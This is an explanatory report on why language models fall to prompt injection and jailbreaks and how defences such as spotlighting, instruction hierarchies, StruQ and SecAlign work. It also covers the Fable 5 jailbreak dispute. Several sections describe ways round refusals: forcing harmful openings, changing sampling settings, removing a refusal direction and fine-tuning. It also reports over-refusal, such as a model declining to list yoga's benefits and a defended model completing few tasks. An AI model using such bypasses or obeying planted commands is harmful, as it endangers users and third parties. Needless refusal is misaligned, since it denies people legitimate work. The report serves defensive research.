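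They then used the probe readings to predict when the user's instruction would win in 160 of Geng and colleagues' conflicts. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on the number of tokens. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Role confusion therefore accounts for some failures of the hierarchy in this model but leaves many unexplained.

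### From correlation to cause

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes injections to succeed. Their rewriting experiment shows that style has an effect, since injections succeeded less often after the style was changed. But a rewrite changes many things at once, and the probe could be measuring something that accompanies successful injections without causing them.

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, raised this objection in a LessWrong post. Using gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card, Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results, then tried to change the model's internal state without changing the text.

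The first method, steering, adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state, in this case one that raises the probe's reading of how much the text resembles reasoning. At the same high reading of about 0.93, text in the imitated style succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten text 25%. This suggested that the reading had no influence on behaviour. However, steering along a direction built to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to show whether the reading mattered.

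Mogford then copied the model's internal state for the rewritten text into a run with the imitated text, and the success rate fell from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop is not evidence about roles in particular.

Two other observations count against the causal claim. About 95% of the internal difference between the imitated and the rewritten text lay outside the directions the probe reads, and the probe's reading no longer predicted success when Mogford compared only texts in the same style. But the tests covered only 16 harmful requests, and Mogford concluded the question was still open.

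One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures role confusion but doesn't control it. Steering along the probe's direction had looked promising in the team's early tests but had not held up. The causal argument rests on the 1,000 attempts with a fixed command. The probe reading comes before the output, so an attempt's success can't have caused the reading. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real role tags and claims about a text's source, and also affect whether the model complies. The author argues that any such factor is perceived role or a part of it.

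This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the framing affects compliance only by changing the perceived role. A framing might also make a command stand out from the surrounding page. The paper's own regression gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because the claimed source still had an effect on success after the researchers controlled for the probe reading. Either the probe measures perceived role imperfectly, or framings also work in some other way.

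More direct evidence of cause comes from research on how models mark their own messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 chat models and found an internal marker for this in about half of them. Inserting the marker into a user's message made the model claim the message as its own, so editing a role-like representation can change behaviour. But claiming a message is different from obeying a planted command, and nobody has yet done an equally clean experiment on injections.

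### Evidence from newer models

Ye and colleagues probed four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, tried an adapted version of the role probe on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 injections against each model and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs, measuring how much the untrusted text resembled system text inside the model.

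On Qwen, the role reading separated successful injections from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82, but it separated failed injections from harmless inputs with an AUROC of only 0.63. On Gemma, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76. The planted text therefore looked more privileged when the attack worked, as role confusion predicts, though the difference was small on Gemma.

However, the probe may partly have been responding to wording that the researchers added to some attacks. To get more successes, they strengthened some failed attacks with a passage that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These strengthened attacks made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 7% on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey also warn that differences in length or type of attack could have affected the probe's readings.

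The same study also tested PIShield, a detector that learns to tell clean prompts from injected ones, and found the opposite pattern. On Qwen, its AUROC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. A blatant injection is easy to recognise and often easy for the model to reject, so a detector that reads internal states may be good at finding the attacks that would have failed anyway.

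The best evidence for misplaced obedience is a result from Dong and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Tembey. It covers 634 steps by a Qwen3-8B agent in which an injection was present and a probe found signs of it in the model's internal state. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 31%, it didn't discuss the risk.

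A model can fail to defend against an attack without doing what the attacker wanted, and it can describe a text as risky without tracking who wrote it. Still, it is hard to attribute that 47% to misperception alone. Both failures probably occur, and their shares may well differ between models and attacks. The evidence supports treating role confusion as a major cause, but not as the whole explanation.

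### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. With role perception, the model ignores a command in a CV because of where the command appears, however the candidate words it. With attack memorisation, the model declines because the command resembles attacks from its training, which doesn't require identifying where the text came from.

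Even when memorisation stops an attack, it can interfere with legitimate requests. An assistant that has learned to treat requests to send interview invitations as suspicious may reject the command hidden in a candidate's CV, but it may also hesitate when the recruiter makes the same request. With role perception, it could obey the recruiter and ignore the command in the CV.

Ye and colleagues claim that current defences rely on memorisation. Their main evidence is that models resist familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones. In their agent test, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against five of six models and 26% of the time against the sixth. A new attack succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time against all six. They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), in whose work skilled people routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark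 scores.

Memorisation would produce this result, but other explanations fit too. A model with decent but imperfect role perception would also do well against fixed tests and fail against people who keep trying until something works. So would a model that perceives roles correctly but sometimes obeys the wrong one. The researchers could attack the closed models in the agent test but not probe them, so their claim is plausible for the models they probed and less certain for the others.

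In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) passed on the researchers' prediction that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception. This would follow if the researchers are right about memorisation, but it applies to models as developers now build them. *ASIDE* (2025) instead changes the architecture so that instructions and data enter the model in different numerical forms, and other researchers are trying to teach models the distinction through training.

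### What to expect from tags and delimiters

A delimiter is a marker that shows where a piece of text begins and ends, and a role tag is a delimiter that also names the source. Both are worth using, and they take a developer almost no effort to add. The right prompt raised GPT-4's separation score from 21% to 95%, and correct tags moved the probe readings in the right direction in all four models Ye and colleagues tested.

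These defences work best against accidents, such as the software manual that made a help chatbot act like a gerbil, because an attacker can keep trying. If a planted request gets through 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. GPT-4's score also came from harmless questions that nobody had adapted to get past the defence.

Stopping untrusted text from producing real role tags is also necessary, but it blocks only one kind of attack. An attacker who can't forge the tag may still be able to write text that the model treats as if it had the tag. Developers could easily miss this, because in most software an attacker who can't forge a credential doesn't get the access it grants.

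This gives some support to the stronger claim about understanding generation. A developer who knows only the modest version would already distrust tags, but one who also knows about role confusion can see why cleaning up forged tags isn't enough, and why a model that rejects every familiar attack may fail on the next one. That should make a buyer more sceptical of a product that only filters special characters or reports a high score on known attacks. It doesn't yet point to a defence that the modest version doesn't.

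For the recruiter's assistant, the developer should put the CV under the tool tag, mark where it begins and ends, and state that it contains information about a candidate and no instructions. The developer should assume that a hidden command will sometimes get through, and decide on that basis which emails the assistant may send without the recruiter's approval.

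## Why trained refusals can fail during generation

The explanation for the abusive letter that the recruiter got on Thursday has to come from what refusal training does to the model's output. Confusion about sources doesn't explain the letter, because the recruiter was the user and the application tagged the request correctly.

### Refusal as a change in probabilities

Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely by raising the scores of tokens that begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split the probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* into two factors:

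$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> is the answer's first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest. Suppose an untrained model begins the abusive letter 60% of the time and, once it has begun, finishes it 90% of the time, so it writes the letter in 54% of cases. If training cuts the chance of beginning to 0.1% but leaves the chance of finishing at 90%, the model writes the letter in 0.09% of cases, or about one in 1,100.

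That model would look safe in most tests. But it can still write the rest of the letter once it has produced the first token, so any context that makes the opening likely again also makes the whole letter likely.

### Competing objectives and uneven generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can favour different tokens. On Thursday, instruction training favoured writing the letter the recruiter wanted and refusal training favoured declining, so the outcome depended on which had the larger effect on the scores.

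The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer kinds of requests it never learned to refuse. A model that has learned not to insult people in chat might still insult them in a formal letter if few of its safety examples were letters.

The researchers designed attacks around these two ideas and tried them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using only an ordinary chat interface. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 that came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

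Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation. A successful attack is only weak evidence for either cause, because one attack can exploit both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not understood well enough.

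Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. A larger model trained on the same mixture of aims has the same conflict, and it gains abilities that safety training may not cover. Providers have since made jailbreaks much harder by improving safety training and adding classifiers, so this progress isn't evidence against their argument about size.

These failures have continued. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) for GPT-5.5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

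### Training that acts on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues studied which part of an answer safety training affects. They tested two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions, comparing a safety-trained version of each with a base version that had no safety training. The safety-trained Llama model began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time.

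The base models gave harmful answers to 69% (Llama) and 85% (Gemma) of the instructions. When their answers were made to start with a refusal phrase, those rates fell to as little as 2% and 1%. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore get nearly all of its effect by making a few opening tokens more likely.

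To check whether it really takes this shortcut, the researchers went through harmful answers token by token and compared the two versions' probabilities for the next token. They used a measure called KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*P* is the trained model's probabilities and *Q* is the base model's. The divergence is zero if they are the same. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. If the trained model gives the refusal 95% and the base model gives it 20%, the divergence is 1.34. If they give it 52% and 50%, the divergence is 0.0008.

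In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. As a result, a trained model often fails to stop once a harmful answer has begun. With five tokens of such an answer already in place, the trained Llama model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time.

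Trained refusals can fail during generation largely because models get little training in stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not naturally start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, the model trains on answers it has generated itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has few chances to penalise it for continuing.

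Research from 2026 mostly confirms the finding. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a standard training method still had only weak effects deep in an answer. Introducing the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to each token's tendency to fit the tokens before it, and suggests that this also creates weaknesses beyond the opening. The evidence comes mainly from open models, so it is less certain how shallow safety training is in the leading closed models.

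A model may also continue writing a harmful answer even when its internal state contains signs that the answer is harmful. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), these signs become clearer as the answer gets longer.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer, which its earlier training had not covered. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal. During training, they left out the harmful opening half the time and otherwise used an opening 1 to 100 tokens long. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, so that it would not start refusing everything.

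The table gives the share of harmful instructions on which each test produced harmful output from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Test | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Hostile input found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

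The repair only slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the repair worked best against the kind of failure used in the training, and the automated search still succeeded almost one time in five. None of these tests involved an attacker who had studied the repaired model.

Shallow training is also easy to undo by accident. Many developers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Gemma's rate hardly changed. When they limited how far fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens, Llama's rate rose only to 3.2%, and its summaries were nearly as good. An employer who fine-tunes the recruiter's assistant on old, polite rejection letters should therefore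 test its refusals again.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the numbers that make up a model's internal states. A direction is a particular way of changing all the numbers in a state together. In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

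The researchers changed the internal state directly, which gives stronger evidence of cause than a probe reading alone. Their result also means that anyone who can edit a model's parameters can largely switch off its refusals, so a developer who runs an open model can't treat those refusals as fixed. A user who only sends text to a hosted model can't make that edit, but Arditi and colleagues found that some hostile inputs also weaken the refusal signal inside the model.

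*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the refusal direction again in the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But describing refusal as a single direction was too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer an incomplete question. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

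However, adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that there were other reasons to decline, such as missing information.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along distinct directions. The study also found that a jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If so, part of the problem resembles misplaced obedience in prompt injection, because the model has the relevant information but its output doesn't reflect it.

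All of these experiments need access to internal states, so outsiders can't repeat them on closed models. For providers, the results suggest that a general push towards refusal is a crude remedy, because the model will also refuse harmless requests, such as questions about yoga.

### Reasoning about policy before answering

A model that must refuse in its first few tokens can't first work out what a request means. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a model to reason about a request before answering. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not on safety data. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy, and then deletes the policy from the prompts. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the policy without seeing it. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning,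 with scores from another model that can read the policy.

This could help with both causes that Wei and colleagues identified. The policy specifies which aim should prevail when two conflict. As it reasons, the model can also restate a disguised request in plain words, which turns an unfamiliar input into one that safety training covers. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests.

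In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the results but pointed out that people had designed the test jailbreaks against models that don't reason this way, and that attackers would adapt.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning influences refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models of moderate size on about 2,500 harmful and 2,900 harmless requests. A simple probe of the internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, although the token itself predicted almost nothing.

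The researchers then kept the first part of a model's reasoning and generated several final answers from it. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The measure of disagreement equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a 95-to-5 split gives 0.19. Some of the reasoning swung between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of those swings had no significant effect on the outcome.

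An early decision can be sound, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. More worryingly, turning reasoning on made each of the four models either more compliant or more cautious overall, and none got better on both harmful and harmless requests.

Safety training often made these models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. The tests used deliberately hard requests, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use.

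These results don't contradict OpenAI's, since o1 was not among the models tested. Training on policy could also improve a model's early decision even if the visible reasoning then changes little. *ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some support for this kind of training. It trained a model to assess a conversation before answering, and found that the effect of training was spread across the assessment instead of concentrated in the first few tokens.

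Copying the method to smaller models has drawbacks. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models on reasoning written by seven others. The trained models kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour. A 14-billion-parameter model also lost about half its score on tests of general ability after learning from a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

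Many of the unsafe answers were also partly due to chance. When the researchers generated eight answers to a request that a model had failed on, often more than half were safe. Choosing the answer that least resembled the untrained model's behaviour reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35%, depending on the test. But this method requires generating eight answers for every request, and it lowered mathematics scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%.

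### Who controls the settings and the opening

If safety depends heavily on the first few tokens, changing those tokens can weaken it. Some sampling settings make unlikely openings more common, and such an opening can lead to an answer that the model would normally refuse to write. Some services have also let developers supply the start of the model's answer. This is useful for fixing a format or tone, but it means that refusal training no longer determines how the answer begins.

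A provider that hosts a model can block both developer-written openings and changes to sampling settings. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic removed support for developer-written openings in its 4.6 models, though the older Haiku 4.5 still accepts them. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that harmful openings supplied this way sometimes worked against Claude Opus 4. Claude Haiku 5.5 can return errors for sampling settings, which restricts the other route, whatever Anthropic's reason for them. Whoever runs an open model controls everything, so only training like Qi and colleagues' can help.

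This supports the stronger claim about understanding generation better than anything in the study of injections does. Someone who knew only that context can sway a model would have no particular reason to train it on answers that begin badly, or to restrict who can write the opening of an answer. But these are mostly the provider's defences. The developer of the recruiter's assistant can choose a model that has them, avoid letting users write the opening, and check the finished letter before it goes out.

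### The Fable 5 dispute

So far, jailbreaks have been easy to recognise because the model either refused or didn't. But in June 2026, a leading model was offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement over whether a jailbreak had occurred and how much it mattered.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Someone soon claimed to have jailbroken it. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this was not a true jailbreak because the attack had not bypassed the separate classifiers. Under a definition of jailbreaking that covers safety training as well as safeguards, getting past the model's own refusals would count as a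 jailbreak.

On 12 June, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

The government was concerned by a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS writes that the researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and that officials heard of similar results from several other companies. The administration, which called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

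Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works only in specific circumstances and does not unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, that the flaws demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases.

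Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid to do so. In her account, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but did ordinary repair work on it. She said the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into tests of the repairs. Moussouris thought the model had worked as intended. She argued that defenders need to find, fix and test flaws, and that a model that couldn't help with that would be worse at fixing bugs.

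Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported a slightly more serious case, in which the model had produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. However, every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user who gets an answer inside this margin has bypassed a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. On this view, the government was right that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but the bypass alone was little evidence of danger.

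The outside evidence on Fable 5 is more mixed than Anthropic's statement suggests. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't say how wide a range of requests the jailbreak worked on, so we can't tell from its report whether the jailbreak was universal.

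The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often when programmers are doing routine coding.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that involve cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

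- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon.

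Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even with the same model output, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could match everything Fable 5 had produced in the June incident, which would put that jailbreak at CJS-0 too. But that rating depends on who makes the comparison and which models they use. In June, CNAS proposed a similar test that also covers whether a jailbreak works in long agent tasks. It wanted government agencies to reproduce each jailbreak and judge its severity. Anthropic is developing its scale with other companies.

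Neither scheme would help the recruiter's employer much. Thursday's jailbreak gave the recruiter no new ability, since anyone can write an abusive letter without a model, but the letter still insulted the candidate who received it.

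## Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore its instructions

The developer of the recruiter's assistant has more control over Monday's injection than over Thursday's jailbreak, because the developer decides how the CV enters the prompt. The provider's training then affects how the model responds to the CV. Both can make a hidden command less likely to get an unqualified candidate invited, but neither can rule it out. Damianakis and Psounis note that the researchers who developed these defences present them as mitigations, not fixes.

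### Assembling the prompt safely

The developer's first job is to give each text the right role tag. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text under a privileged tag more influence over a model. If the application puts the CV under the system tag by mistake, this training helps the candidate, so better training makes a wrong tag more dangerous.

Mistakes are most likely with text that reaches the prompt indirectly. The hidden command can survive in another model's summary of the CV or in a note the assistant saves about the candidate. Damianakis and Psounis give no authority to messages from helper models or to automatically saved memories, so these belong under the tool tag too. If the recruiter uploads the CV directly, no tool is involved, but the developer can add a dummy tool that only returns the data, as Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) did in *Meta-SecAlign*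 when they tested commercial models.

The CV must also be unable to produce a real role tag. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that deletes reserved markers from the data. The filter runs repeatedly until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another. A developer can check this step by running a test CV containing the characters of a role tag and reading the resulting tokens.

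### Marking every word

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways to make untrusted text look different from the rest of the prompt. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, call the family spotlighting:

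- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so a line of the CV might become "Managed^a^team^of^four".
- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

Delimiting marks only the edges of a long CV, whereas the other two methods mark all of it.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted request to reply with a particular keyword, and counted how often models complied. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 50% to 60% of the time when summarising the documents. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document hardly helped, but adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. When the task was answering questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

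Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply, though GPT-4 still did well on most of the tests. The near-zero attack success rates for encoding are less impressive as a result, because they came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model that can't read encoded text properly will also miss the commands in it. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against relying on delimiters, since an attacker who learns the system prompt can imitate them.

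These tests were easy because they used one kind of planted request, which nobody had adapted to the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also raises doubts about why the method works. It describes a version for email that inserts a marker every eight characters. This version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections, while the model could still summarise the email.

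If marking worked by showing the model where text came from, it should protect against any wording of the attacker's command, but if it works by disrupting tokens, it protects only against wording that it disrupts. The Gemini version split words, whereas Microsoft's replaced only the spaces between them, so the finding may not fully apply to Microsoft's version. But many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so replacing spaces changes the tokens too.

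This partly supports the stronger claim about understanding generation. A developer who knows how tokenizers work has a reason to test the marking in every language that candidates use. They should also score the same clean CVs with and without marking, because those scores would be the first to show a drop in quality.

### Training a model on the hierarchy

Marks and tags only help if the model takes them into account. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do so. The researchers wanted the model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones, and to ignore or refuse those that don't. For example, if the recruiter asks for the assessment in French, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's instructions.

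To create training examples with compatible instructions, the researchers had a model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions. They placed these at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. In the recruiter's case, the model would be trained to assess a CV containing a hidden command as it would assess the same CV without the command.

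For web pages and other tool results, the researchers assumed that every instruction conflicts. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections, and planted these in search results. They left out examples from other tools to test whether the training carried over to them.

Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. The rule for tool results is also too strict for some real work. A recruiter might ask the assistant to follow the scoring guide in a file, and a model that never follows instructions in files would leave the task unfinished. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss this failure.

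### Separating prompt and data

StruQ reduces the hierarchy to two levels, the prompt and the data. Software marks each with its own reserved tokens, and training teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. One of the paper's examples is an application that scores CVs from 1 to 10.

Chen and colleagues started from an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They left a random half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they planted an instruction from another example in it, sometimes behind fake markers, and kept the answer to the original instruction as the correct one. Examples without data also stayed unchanged. Training minimises

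$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where *x* is the prompt with the planted instruction and *y<sub>w</sub>* is the correct answer. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable.

The instructions planted in StruQ's training data are ordinary tasks from the same collection as the real ones, so the model has to use their location to tell which to follow. If every planted instruction were obviously malicious, the model could get the right answer by recognising malice instead.

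The researchers suspect this helps explain why StruQ did better than BIPIA, an earlier defence whose planted instructions differed in kind from the real ones. One simple attack succeeded against BIPIA 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test set, but 54% on StruQ's. The two defences also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, though some had succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models. The best prompt-only defence they tried, which repeated the task after the data, still allowed a strong attack to succeed 39% of the time. They measured usefulness by having a judging model compare each model's answers with those of an older model. Llama's win rate hardly changed, and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. However, an automated search for attacks,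 with access to the models' internals, still succeeded against StruQ more than half the time.

StruQ also depends on the application to mark which text is data. That is easy for software that scores CVs, but Chen and colleagues doubt that people in an open-ended chat would label each part of their messages.

### Training on the wrong answer as well

StruQ's loss makes the correct answer more likely but doesn't directly penalise the answer the attacker wants. A model can produce an enormous number of texts, so making one more likely may barely reduce the probability of another. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on both answers.

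Each training example has three parts. In the recruiter's case, *x* would be the prompt with the hidden command in the CV, *y<sub>w</sub>* an honest assessment, and *y<sub>l</sub>* an invitation to the candidate. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_i = \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

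Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and *q* is the probability assigned by a fixed copy from before training. The logarithms *g<sub>w</sub>* and *g<sub>l</sub>* measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in probability count.

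At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the assessment twice as likely and the invitation 1,000 times less likely, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 6.91), or 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38. Most of that improvement comes from suppressing the invitation, which StruQ's loss doesn't reward directly.

Software can create the training examples by inserting an instruction from one existing example into the data of another. The dataset already contains the answers to both instructions, so nobody has to write the examples by hand.

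In tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. The strongest automated attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time respectively, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. The models' general usefulness didn't fall.

The paper concludes that the defence generalises well to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks". This is a broad claim to base on 208 test cases, almost all with the same planted request to print a particular word.

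*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to a hierarchy with five levels and also makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is. For example, overriding the platform's safety rules is worse than overriding an instruction at a lower level.

### A model that ignores its user

Some of the same researchers later found that SecAlign can make a model much worse at completing tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues applied it to the larger Llama-3.3-70B and tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks, but the SecAlign version completed only 6.2%.

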